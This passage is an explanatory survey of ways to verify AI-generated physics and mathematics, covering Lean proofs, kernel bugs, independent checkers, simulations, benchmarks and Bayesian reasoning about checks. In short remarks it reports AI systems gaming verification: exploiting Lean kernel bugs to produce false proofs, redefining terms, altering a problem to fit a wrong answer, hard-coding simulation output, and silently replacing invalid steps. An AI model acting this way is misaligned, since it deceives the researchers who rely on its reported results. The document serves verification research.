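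A person who knows Lean can usually compare the two statements quickly. Buzzard's example is a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, named `FermatsLastTheorem`, which states that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when all four are natural numbers and $n$ is at least 3. The code compiles, but the statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. This kind of mistake does little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement, but a statement that is too weak does more harm because it can be proved.

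The comparison is much harder when the statement rests on new definitions. In November, a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture relied on over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement of this theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense, because if a definition had accidentally excluded one of the groups, the list would be incomplete and the theorem false. But a definition that included too much could leave the theorem true and easier to prove.

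Compiling the code can also be difficult. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to endorse the proof until it compiled on a computer Anthropic lent him, which had 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also recommends running such code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because a Lean file is a program and could delete the user's files.

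Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs at most three standard axioms, so a physical assumption that someone added as an axiom is easy to spot in the list, as is a leftover `sorry`. The list doesn't include hypotheses, because they are part of the theorem's statement, and it doesn't reveal unfaithful definitions.

By mid-November, nobody had systematically asked all four questions about the whole release. Buzzard has no reason to expect the remaining tests to fail. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. A dimensional check would have missed the wrong sign, but Lean would have rejected a proof that contained it.

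In *The Footprint Moved*, the website Artificial Wasteland reports a check of the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems in the others now listed an extra standard axiom, although nobody had edited the files. Thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files prove. Such overstatement was the most common fault, and no kernel can detect it, though this is a tiny sample from one website.

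### The false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The kernel is also a program, and it can have bugs. In July 2026, one of these bugs let Lean accept an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Ramana Kumar published the AI-assisted "disproof" on 25 July, and it contained no `sorry`.

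In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains that the kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. This made it possible to prove a contradiction, and from that the negation of the Collatz conjecture. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers published a fix an hour later and released a corrected version of Lean the same day.

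The bug was in the program, not in the logical rules it implements. An honest mistake in a derivation would not have triggered it, because Lean's other checks normally catch such a definition before it reaches the kernel. Lean's release note describes the danger as coming from malicious code. AI makes this case more plausible, because training that rewards a model for every proof the checker accepts can also reward it for finding a flaw in the checker.

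Lean's release notes for August 2026 describe several more bugs, found within weeks, that allowed false proofs. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found one using the company's internal models and reported it, and an OpenAI agent then used it to write two different false proofs. The developers fixed these bugs too, but three weeks of good bug-hunting is hardly enough to show that none are left.

### What independent checkers add

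An independent checker is a separate program that rechecks a finished proof against Lean's logical rules, so a false proof has to pass two programs. In June 2026, Lean's slides listed the official kernel and three other checkers, along with a website where anyone can submit more. The main external checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language from the official kernel.

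The July bug was not in nanoda, but the Collatz "disproof" passed a week-old version of nanoda because of an unrelated bug, which the nanoda developers had fixed shortly before the Lean bug became known. De Moura concludes that a second kernel still helps, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but only if people keep both programs up to date. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

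A second checker adds less if it shares code or ideas with the first. The checker lean4lean had the July bug because its code for handling these definitions was translated from the official kernel. In August, nanoda rejected the two false proofs from OpenAI's agent but accepted a false proof that used another of the kernel bugs.

The lean4lean project also aims to prove that the kernel correctly implements Lean's rules. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that this work had already uncovered one bug that allowed false proofs. The proof doesn't yet cover the part of the kernel that failed in July. De Moura writes that extending the proof to that part would have exposed the July bug.

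If a model controls the whole file, it can redefine a term so that an easy theorem looks like a hard one. Lean's reference manual recommends a program called comparator for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI". Someone first writes the theorem and its definitions in a trusted file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted proof establishes the same theorem and uses only the permitted axioms. It can also run nanoda, which is worthwhile because some of the recent kernel bugs affected comparator too. But no combination of these tools can detect that the trusted file misstates the scientific claim.

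### Is trusting Lean an appeal to authority?

Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician, believes results that Lean has checked, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". He sees a proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who accepts a claim only when forced to. Lean automates the sceptic's role, so a mathematician who reads only the certificate has not tried and failed to refute the claim, and does not yet know that it is true.

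DeMillo and Lipton (2026) are much harsher in *The Industrialization of Noise*. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes trusted through a social process in which people read, criticize, generalize and use it. They call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" and expect such floods of papers to use up the limited attention this process depends on.

Friedman is right that relying on a certificate means trusting other people's work, including the kernel and the libraries. But scientists take most results on authority anyway, and the usual authorities are not very reliable. The 2006 theorem on the stability of Higgs potentials had been widely cited for years before Tooby-Smith formalized it and found it was false. A kernel is an unusually good authority because anyone can rerun the check or write a rival program to test it. A claim about the July bug was settled in days.

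The objection is stronger when applied to the meaning of the result. A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement is faithful to the intended claim, so somebody still has to understand the claim. In physics, that understanding also tells people where a result applies, and a 13-million-line proof is of little help there. Formalization can let readers concentrate on statements and definitions instead of proofs, but DeMillo and Lipton could fairly answer that 722 statements in seventeen branches of mathematics are still a lot to read.

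### Testing whether a statement is faithful

One way to test a definition is to prove lemmas that pin it down. The earlier theorem that kinetic energy is never negative doesn't expose the faulty definition $mv^2$, and neither does a lemma that doubling the speed quadruples the energy. A better pair is that a particle at rest has no kinetic energy, and that the energy $K$ grows with speed at a rate equal to the momentum, $dK/dv = mv$. Together they leave only one possibility:

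$$K(v) = \int_0^v ms\,ds = \tfrac12 mv^2.$$

The wrong definition fails because its derivative is $2mv$. A similar lemma exposes the circular definition of the pendulum's period. A period should be the time the pendulum takes to return to its starting angle with the same velocity. Anyone who tries to prove from the exact equation of motion that the formula gives this time will find that it does not for any swing, however small, and that the formula needs an approximation the definition did not state.

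However, lemmas only test definitions against each other. If the same person had defined momentum as $2mv$, $mv^2$ would pass. A model that writes both the definitions and the lemmas can easily repeat a misunderstanding in both, so it is better if the lemmas come from someone else or a textbook.

Checking known special cases takes less work. Trying $a = b = c = 0$ is enough to expose the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Similarly, requiring the author to give one concrete example that satisfies all the hypotheses exposes any contradiction between them. For `slow_pendulum`, that example would have to be a number that is at most 1/5 and equals 10. A successful example shows that the theorem applies to something, but perhaps only to something trivial, such as a pendulum that isn't moving.

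Checking special cases also misses errors that occur outside those cases. The false stability condition from 2006 gives the right answer except on the boundary between stable and unstable potentials, so a typical test case would have passed. A formula can also match a known limit because someone built the limit into it, as Claude did in Schwartz's project.

In back-translation, a model turns the Lean code back into ordinary language, and someone compares the result with the original claim. This lets physicists who don't read Lean follow the code, and it can reveal a "for some" that should be a "for every". But Bastounis and colleagues point out that the new text may not be faithful to the code either. A model translating code with the name `FermatsLastTheorem` may well write out the familiar theorem and overlook the zeros.

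Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the task is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop). This rules out a perfect translator but doesn't show how often a good one will be right about ordinary papers. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra which parts of the Navier–Stokes proof they suspected, it described each mismatch in about three minutes. That is encouraging, but searching a whole proof without such hints is harder.

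Human review is still necessary because someone has to decide what the claim was supposed to mean. It works well when the statement is short and its definitions are familiar, but badly on 5,600 lines of new definitions. In *FormalScience*, a physicist who was reviewing the material for drift missed it.

When a statement reuses definitions from Mathlib or Physlib that people have already examined, reviewers only need to read the new parts closely. Frequent use also tests a definition, because sooner or later a wrong one will make an expected theorem impossible to prove. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but warn against rushing to formalize everything, and they expect lasting damage if it is done poorly. A bad definition in a shared library affects every result that uses it, and one that nobody uses can stay wrong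 indefinitely, as the value for lumens per watt did in an earlier Lean library.

A good definition can also be wrong for a new purpose. Krippendorf and colleagues intend their `Particle` for slow particles and recommend documenting such limits, but the type accepts any velocity. Someone could reuse it for an electron at 90% of the speed of light. Every theorem in the library would still hold, but the calculated energy would be less than a third of the real one.

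## Simulations and numerical cross-checks

One way to check a formula is to compute the same quantity by a second method for a few particular cases and compare the results. This can distinguish a factor of 1/16 from a factor of 1/8, which a dimensional check can't, and it is often easier than writing a Lean proof. The second method may be a simulation, which uses a system's equations to compute its behavior in small steps, or a different formula or algorithm. The check needs the claimed formula, the equations, some test values and a tolerance. It rejects the formula if the two results differ by more than the tolerance, but it is inconclusive if the simulation's own error is too large.

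### A pendulum released at one radian

Dimensional analysis left the pendulum's period with an unknown function of the starting angle $\theta_0$. With the leading correction for moderate swings, the ratio of the real period to the textbook value $2\pi\sqrt{\ell/g}$ is $R \approx 1 + \theta_0^2/16$. If a text had $1 + \theta_0^2/8$ instead, its formula would give 1.125 at one radian (about 57 degrees) rather than 1.0625.

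With time in units of $\sqrt{\ell/g}$, the equation of motion is $\ddot\theta = -\sin\theta$. A simple program advances the angle in steps of length $h$:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \tfrac12 h^2\sin\theta_0, \qquad \theta_{n+1} = 2\theta_n - \theta_{n-1} - h^2\sin\theta_n.$$

The period is four times the time the pendulum takes to reach the vertical. With small steps the program gives $R = 1.0663$, so the false formula is off by 0.059 and the correct one by 0.004. The smaller error arises because the correction is only the first term of a series. Adding the next term, $11\theta_0^4/3072$, gives 1.0661.

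Testing at a single amplitude can still mislead. The equally false formula $1 + \theta_0^2/15$ gives 1.0667, which is closer to the simulated value than the correct formula's result. A second run at half the amplitude shows which formula is correct.

| Starting angle | Simulation | $1+\theta_0^2/16$ | $1+\theta_0^2/15$ | $1+\theta_0^2/8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 radian | 1.0663 | 1.0625 | 1.0667 | 1.1250 |
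| 0.5 radians | 1.0159 | 1.0156 | 1.0167 | 1.0313 |

If the $\theta_0^2$ term is right, the leftover error comes from the $\theta_0^4$ term and should shrink about 16-fold when the angle halves. With the correct formula, the error shrinks 17-fold. With $\theta_0^2/8$ it shrinks only about fourfold, and with $\theta_0^2/15$ it grows.

### Testing the simulation

Every simulation that moves in steps has a discretization error, which should shrink as the steps do. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on simulating fluid flow, recommends running the same case on two or more successively finer grids. The error should approach zero, apart from the computer's rounding. For the pendulum, the "grid" is the series of time steps:

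| Step $h$ | Simulated $R$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0648 | 0.00156 |
| 0.1 | 1.0659 | 0.00039 |
| 0.05 | 1.0662 | 0.00010 |

The observed order of convergence measures how fast the error falls. If $E_h$ is the error with step $h$, and $r$ is the factor between two step sizes, then

$$p = \frac{\ln(E_{rh}/E_h)}{\ln r}.$$

The errors in the first two rows give a convergence order of $\ln(0.00156/0.00039)/\ln 2 = 2$. This is the theoretical order expected for this method, so the program passes. If the exact answer is unknown, the differences between three successive runs can replace the errors. Here the differences are 0.00117 and 0.00029, and their ratio is also about 4. Adding a third of the last difference to the last result gives 1.0663, which is a better estimate than any of the runs.

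The observed order can reveal a mistake even when the final number looks right. If a programmer forgets the ½ in the first step, the results still approach 1.0663, but the error only halves each time, so the observed order is 1. An order that is too high also needs an explanation. In *Numerical scheme for solving the nonuniformly forced cubic and quintic Swift-Hohenberg equations* (2020), a second-order program showed an order of about 4 in one test because errors cancelled for the particular solution used.

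### Manufactured solutions

Measuring the error directly requires a known answer, and most equations worth simulating have none. The method of manufactured solutions gets around this by choosing the answer first and changing the equation to fit. For the pendulum, choose $\theta(t) = \cos t$. This doesn't satisfy $\ddot\theta + \sin\theta = 0$, but it does satisfy

$$\ddot\theta + \sin\theta = s(t), \qquad s(t) = \sin(\cos t) - \cos t.$$

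The programmer adds the source term $s(t)$ to the code, runs it with several step sizes and compares the results with $\cos t$. It doesn't matter that no free pendulum swings like this. *A hybrid discrete exterior calculus and finite difference method for anelastic convection* (2023) notes that a manufactured solution can be physically unrealistic.

If the program uses $\theta$ instead of $\sin\theta$, its error stops shrinking at some fixed size. Salari and Knupp, in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, report that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. They also used blind tests to show which mistakes it can't detect. A wrong value of $g$, for instance, would go undetected if the program used it in both the equation and the source term.

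The method also works on machine-generated code. *OpenSBLI* (2016), a system that generates solvers automatically, used it to test schemes of six orders, from 2 to 12, halving the grid spacing four times. The results supported the generated code, except for an anomaly in the twelfth-order test. Each halving should cut a twelfth-order error by a factor of 4,096, so the error probably became too small for the computer's precision.

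### Limits, symmetries and a second algorithm

Limiting cases, where the answer is already known, can be checked without a simulation. As $\theta_0$ shrinks to zero, $R$ must approach 1, and all three formulas in the pendulum table pass this check. A pendulum released exactly upside down stays there, so $R$ grows without limit as $\theta_0$ approaches $\pi$. The correct formula gives 1.62 at that angle, so a test there would reject it unless someone had recorded that the formula holds only for moderate swings.

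Symmetry rules out other errors. A pendulum's period is the same whether it starts from the left or the right, so $R$ can't contain a term like $\theta_0/15$, which changes sign with $\theta_0$. But symmetry can't distinguish $\theta_0^2/16$ from $\theta_0^2/8$, because neither changes sign.

Conservation laws test the simulation more than the formula. Without friction, $\tfrac12\dot\theta^2 - \cos\theta$ should stay nearly constant. A drift means something is wrong, but a constant value is weaker evidence that the simulation is right. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) includes a test of its heat-flow simulator in which the program solves its nonlinear equations too loosely. It still conserves energy, but temperatures during heating are wrong by more than half a degree.

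An independent algorithm is a stronger check because it doesn't share the simulation's numerical errors. The pendulum has an exact one. Start with the numbers 1 and $\cos(\theta_0/2)$, and repeatedly replace them with their average and the square root of their product. The two numbers quickly meet, and $R$ is one divided by their common value. At one radian:

| Round | Average | Square root of the product |
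|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0.877583 |
| 1 | 0.938791 | 0.936794 |
| 2 | 0.937792 | 0.937792 |

The result is $1/0.937792 = 1.0663$, calculated without time steps. Agreement between two programs is less convincing if nobody has tested the second one. According to the documentation for Nalu, a fluid-flow program, code-to-code comparison is not considered rigorous because the other code has errors too.

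### A formula for gluons proposed by GPT-5.2

In early 2026, checks of this kind supported a new formula that a language model had proposed for gluon scattering amplitudes. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists use scattering amplitudes to calculate the probability of a collision's outcome. Each gluon has a plus or minus helicity, which describes its spin relative to its motion. Physicists often presumed that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero if only one gluon has minus helicity. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) showed that it can be nonzero when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. This alignment requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so no collider can test the result directly.

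The physicists calculated cases with up to six gluons by hand, and the last of these had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the expressions for the case where one gluon decays into all the others, noticed a pattern, and proposed a formula for any number $n$:

$$A_n = \prod_{m=2}^{n-1} \frac{a_m + b_m}{2}.$$

Here $a_m$ and $b_m$ are the signs, +1 or −1, of certain combinations of the momenta. Each factor is therefore −1, 0 or 1, and so is the product. An internal OpenAI model then proved the formula. The proof took about 12 hours of reasoning, according to Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026).

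The pattern came from the cases with three to six gluons, so agreement with those cases is not an independent test. Guevara and colleagues checked the general formula by hand against the Berends–Giele recursion, which builds each amplitude from amplitudes with fewer particles and is equivalent to summing all the Feynman diagrams. The recursion dates from the 1980s, so the model had no influence on it.

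They also checked the formula against Weinberg's soft theorem. When one gluon's energy goes to zero, the amplitude must become a known factor times the amplitude without that gluon. This is easy to see for the last gluon, because the last factor in the product is the one the theorem requires and the remaining factors are the formula for $n-1$ gluons. The formula also satisfied several identities that relate amplitudes with the gluons in different orders.

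These tests vary in strength. The soft theorem and the identities only relate amplitudes to each other, so a formula that doubled every amplitude would still satisfy them all. It would fail the recursion check, because the recursion starts from fixed values.

### When the simulation has the same wrong equations

All the checks on the pendulum depended on $\ddot\theta = -\sin\theta$ being the right equation. Suppose a model has to find the period for a release from the horizontal and wrongly replaces $\sin\theta$ with $\theta$. It derives $R = 1$, but the correct value is 1.180. It then checks its result with a simulation that also uses $\ddot\theta = -\theta$, so the simulation gives 1.000 too.

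The simulation's tests don't reveal that it solves the wrong equation. Its error shrinks at the expected rate, and it conserves that equation's energy, $\tfrac12\dot\theta^2 + \tfrac12\theta^2$. It also passes a manufactured-solution test if the model derives the source term from the same equation. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016), which tests a plasma simulation toolkit, describes code verification as a purely mathematical exercise.

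This is the main weakness of simulation as a check on AI-written derivations, because the same model often writes both. One remedy is to start the simulation from more basic equations than the derivation does. A program that tracks the bob's horizontal and vertical position under gravity and the pull of the string, without using an equation for the angle, gives 1.180 and exposes the error. Someone else can also supply the equations or take them from a textbook. Both programs would still leave out air resistance, and only a measurement can show whether that matters.

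The comparison is also worthless if the simulation never ran or someone adjusted its output, as happened with the hard-coded curves in PRBench and the plots in Schwartz's project.

### Tuned parameters and good fits

An adjustable parameter can hide a wrong equation. Suppose a student measures $g$ with a one-metre pendulum released at one radian, but uses the small-swing formula. The measured period is 2.14 seconds, and the formula fits it exactly with $g = 8.63$ metres per second squared instead of 9.81. The student would have to change the amplitude to find the error, because at one radian the period is 6.6% longer than the textbook value for every string length. The formula therefore fits data from strings of any length with the same wrong $g$, and correctly predicts the period of the next string.

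Weston and colleagues built a benchmark around this kind of situation. An AI agent has to measure how well a plate conducts heat, how much heat it stores and how fast it loses heat to the air. The agent starts with one heating experiment, can design four more, and fits the data with a simulator that may be too coarse or lack some physics. The plate is a finer simulation, so the true values are known exactly. For each property, the agent gives a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value.

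In one example, the plate has a glued joint that the simulator does not model. The best fit looks nearly perfect, but the fitted conductivity is 12% too low. The residuals look small on the graph, but they form a pattern and reach about 25 times the measurement noise.

Across 93 tasks, nine models handled numerical problems much better than missing physics. When the only fault was a coarse solver, the ranges of GPT-6 Astra and four recent Claude models always contained the true values. When the simulator lacked physics and no better one was available, the results at default settings were:

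| Model | Ranges containing the true value |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% |
| Three open-weight models | 20–38% |

When the current Claude models and Astra predicted a further, hidden measurement in the same tasks, it always fell within their stated range. As with the student's pendulum, the predictions were right but the answer for the physical property was often wrong, so a check of predictions alone would have accepted most of these models' answers.

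Astra succeeded mostly by choosing experiments in which the faulty simulator was accurate. In one task, the conductivity rose with temperature, but the simulator treated it as constant. Astra heated the sample gently and reported 0.70, the true value, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72. Opus heated it strongly and reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Extrapolating Opus's own two fits to zero heating would have given 0.71. Telling the Claude 5.5 models to widen their ranges changed nothing. More reasoning did help. Opus reached 97% at its second-highest effort setting, though each task cost about 11 times as much.

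Two errors can also cancel each other out, and modellers call these compensating errors. Weston and colleagues cite another study in which an agent tuned a model of city surfaces. The agent improved the model's overall fit, but the improvements failed tests of the individual processes, which suggests that they came from errors cancelling.

### Revisions that fit better and predict worse

SciResearch-Eval gave its agents a simulator, whereas *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) requires agents to work out the equations themselves. *UNSATZ* generates "worlds", such as a small ecosystem with two visible populations and two hidden food stores. An agent has a limited budget for experiments and writes candidate equations, and a separate program fits the coefficients. The final equations must then predict the results of new experiments, which include unfamiliar starting conditions, new interventions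 and, in most worlds, much longer runs. For worlds without randomness, the error in the worst group of tests must stay below a tenth of the system's variation.

GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 worlds, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and seven other models solved between 17 and 24. Most of the failures were not due to a lack of data. In 268 of the 490 failed attempts, the benchmark's program could pass the tests when it was given the true equations with unknown coefficients and fitted them to the agent's own data from random starting values.

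In 235 of the 510 attempts with more than one submission, the agent's final equations predicted worse than an earlier version. Ji and colleagues could compare the two versions on the same data in 48 of these cases. In 35 of them, the final version had the lower training error, meaning that it fitted the purchased data better. Agents lost a solved world through such revisions in only 7 of 720 attempts, though.

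In the ecosystem, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash made a revision that cut the training error by 76% and raised the test error from 0.29 to 126. It had removed a term that kept the second population $b$ in check. At the lowest feeding rate, the new equation was

$$\dot b = -0.427\,b + 0.441\,b^2,$$

which grows without limit once $b$ exceeds 0.97. None of the purchased runs at that feeding rate got that far.

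Good predictions don't guarantee the right mechanism. Of the 230 final programs that passed, 224 had terms that differed from those in the true equations. Many of these differences may be harmless, because different equations can describe the same behaviour. But GPT-6 Astra's successful ecosystem model mixed up which population depletes which food store, an error that would matter to a biologist.

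### Checkers built from a library of laws

Checks can also test the solution to a single physics problem. In *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted to train models that don't change a problem to suit their answer. In their main example, a model gets the geometry of a sliding ball wrong and derives $v^2 = -gR$, which is impossible. It then sets the electric field in the problem to zero instead of correcting the geometry.

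Yang and colleagues extracted 147 law templates, such as conservation of energy, from the solutions to a set of physics problems. For each training problem, a language model fills in the relevant templates to produce a checker, at a cost of about half a cent. The model being trained writes its solution as pseudocode, and a small translator turns this into a program that the checker can run. The checker then performs three kinds of test:

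- **Invariants:** the quantities satisfy the laws, such as energy conservation.
- **Trace consistency:** the intermediate values agree with each other.
- **Perturbations:** changing an input changes the output as expected. If a speed should grow as the square root of a radius, for example, a 10% larger radius should give a speed about 4.9% higher.

Among solutions that ran and had correct answers, the checker completely rejected 4.9%. Yang and colleagues put false acceptances at 15.8%. One false acceptance involved a series circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. The circuit's bandwidth is $R/L$, where $R$ is now the resistance and $L$ the inductance, but the solution gave $R/(2L)$. The program had computed the right number, and the checker tested that number rather than the formula written afterwards. A perturbation test of the written formula would also have missed the error, because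 doubling $L$ halves both expressions.

Some false rejections came from mismatched conventions. One correct solution counted work done *on* a gas as positive, while the checker counted work done *by* the gas as positive, so the solution failed four of the checker's nine tests.

These checks helped in training as one of several signals. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 47.9% on held-out problems when training rewarded the setup, the checks and the final answer, compared with 32.8% when it rewarded only the final answer. Part of the gain came from the format of the training examples. The method is harder to apply to new research because the pipeline uses the reference solution to decide which relations each checker should test.

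### Finite samples and certified bounds

Simulations only test the cases that someone runs. If a formula is wrong for 1% of possible inputs, 100 random tests will all miss the error about 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. Testing extreme cases is better, but the inputs where a formula fails can be hard to guess, as they were for the two-Higgs-doublet potential.

Random variation also makes similar formulas hard to tell apart. If each measured period has a random error of 10%, the average of $N$ measurements has an error of about $10\%/\sqrt N$. The formulas with $\theta_0^2/16$ and $\theta_0^2/15$ differ by only 0.4% at one radian, so it would take about 2,500 measurements to make that difference twice the error of the average.

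Certified bounds can close some of these gaps. An ordinary calculation returns a number that is probably close to the answer, while a certified one returns a range that provably contains it. The algorithm with averages and square roots provides a simple example. The square root of a product of two positive numbers never exceeds their average, so the common value always lies between the two current numbers. One round is therefore enough to prove that

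$$\frac{2}{1+\cos(\theta_0/2)} \;\le\; R \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{\cos(\theta_0/2)}}.$$

At one radian, $R$ must lie between 1.0652 and 1.0675, which excludes 1.125. The bounds also hold at every other angle below $\pi$. For all angles above zero and up to one radian, the upper bound is smaller than $1 + \theta_0^2/8$, so that formula is too large throughout that range, which no finite number of simulations could establish.

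For longer calculations, a program can use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range and rounds the ends outward, so that rounding can't push the true value outside. The ranges may become so wide that the program can't confirm or refute the claim. A proof assistant can also check the argument behind a bound. Krippendorf and colleagues suggest using formal proofs to establish when two algorithms give equivalent results, or how far apart approximate ones can be. Such a proof could replace the usual comparison of two programs on a few examples. However, a bound derived from $\ddot\theta = -\theta$ would still certify the wrong period for a pendulum released from the horizontal.

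## What a claim gains by passing several checks

Every check misses some kinds of error, so running several can catch more. How much more depends mostly on whether the checks miss the same errors.

### Which checks catch which errors

The table covers the six kinds of error from the pendulum examples and assumes that someone has encoded the claim faithfully. "Rules out" means that no claim with the error can pass the check, "may catch" means that the check stops some such claims but lets others pass, and "misses" means that the check doesn't test for the error. An experiment is a measurement on the real system.

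| Kind of error | Dimensions | Richer types | Proof assistant | Simulation | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dimension | rules out | rules out | rules out | may catch | may catch |
| Wrong number or sign | misses | may catch | rules out | may catch | may catch |
| Invalid step, right result | may catch | may catch | may catch | misses | misses |
| Invented result | misses | misses | may catch | may catch | may catch |
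| Wrong premise | misses | may catch | may catch | may catch | may catch |
| Formula carried over from another system | may catch | may catch | may catch | may catch | may catch |

A single simulation run can miss a dimensional error. The upside-down formula $T = 2\pi\sqrt{g/\ell}$ gives the right number of seconds for a pendulum 9.81 metres long, because $\ell$ and $g$ then have the same numerical value. Richer types catch a wrong number caused by mixing units, such as joules and calories, but not one caused by dropping a factor of 2.

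A proof assistant rules out a wrong number only if the starting equations are right. It doesn't rule out an invalid step in the written derivation, because an AI model can replace that step with a valid one in the formal proof without saying so. It checks whether an invented coefficient follows from the algebra, but it accepts without checking any invented data entered as a hypothesis.

Proof assistants and simulations catch a wrong premise only if they start from more basic equations than the derivation does. A dimensional check catches a carried-over formula only when the renaming is inconsistent, as with stiffness and capacitance. Only an experiment compares the equations with the real system, but it rules nothing out completely because it has limited precision and covers only some conditions.

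### Calculation errors and conceptual errors in PHYRD

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, provide some evidence on which errors computation removes. They gave 43 problems to five models (Qwen3.7-Max, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2, DeepSeek v4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol). Each problem changes a condition in a published theoretical physics paper, and the model has to work out what follows. Every model attempted the problems with and without tools. For four of the models, the tools were a Python environment with libraries for algebra and numerical work, and a search engine for papers. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol through its ordinary chat interface.

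The problems have several parts, and the table counts the incorrectly answered parts by their main error. It covers the 209 cases in which a model gave a final answer both with and without tools.

| Main error | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 123 | 67 |
| Conceptual | 70 | 75 |
| Missing or unsupported argument | 74 | 50 |
| Unproved inference | 28 | 16 |

GLM accounts for the rise in conceptual errors. The published counts imply that its conceptual errors rose from 10 to 23, while those of the other four models fell from 60 to 52. Calculation errors in those four fell much further, from 93 to 43, so the contrast between the two kinds of error doesn't depend on GLM. The runs with tools also allowed longer answers and more rounds of work, so Zhang and colleagues don't attribute the whole difference to the tools.

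One of DeepSeek's conceptual errors shows why computation may not help. It concluded that three polynomials had a common root because each pair shared one. But if their roots are {1, 1/2, 1/3}, {1, 1/4} and {1/2, 1/4}, each pair shares a root and no root belongs to all three. A program could confirm the root shared by each pair without revealing that the conclusion is wrong.

A simple check can catch some conceptual errors. In a string theory problem from another part of the benchmark, Qwen gave a sum of vibration frequencies as an energy. The frequencies in that problem were pure numbers and the energy was not, so a dimensional check would have rejected the answer.

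### How much one pass is worth

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 5% of a large batch of claims are true, and that each check passes 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If the checks make their mistakes independently, 10,000 claims thin out like this:

| Checks passed | True claims left | False claims left | Share that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
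| one | 475 | 1,900 | 20% |
| two | 451 | 380 | 54% |
| three | 429 | 76 | 85% |

The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability. In terms of odds (the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false),

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{false})}.$$

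If a check passes 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones, each pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. For a claim that starts with a 5% probability of being true, one pass raises the odds from 1:19 to 1:4, a probability of 20%. If the check passes only 2% of false claims, the ratio is 47.5, and one pass raises the probability from 5% to 71%.

The starting share of true claims matters as much as the check. If half the claims were true to begin with, one pass of the weaker check would raise the probability that a claim is true to 83%. A starting share of half may be more realistic for a strong model solving a well-posed problem, while 5% might suit a batch of speculative analogies. Without an estimate of the starting share, a reader who is told that a claim passed can't calculate how likely it is to be true.

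The table's figures also hold only if the checks are independent. If a second check accepts exactly the same claims as the first, the probability stays at 20% however many times the claim passes.

### Why checks fail on the same claims

Most of the direct measurements of shared errors concern language models used as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. If $k$ judges have an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors, their votes are worth about

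$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never take the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of that quality would have been right about 99.99% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss for ten judges, which were worth about 3.5.

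Judging sentences is very different from checking physics, but the correlation shows how quickly the benefit of a second check can shrink. If two checks each pass a share $f$ of false claims and their errors have correlation $\phi$, a false claim that passed one has a chance of

$$f + \phi\,(1-f)$$

of passing the other. With $f = 0.2$ and $\phi = 0.391$ this is 51%, and the probability that a claim is true after two passes is 32% instead of 54%.

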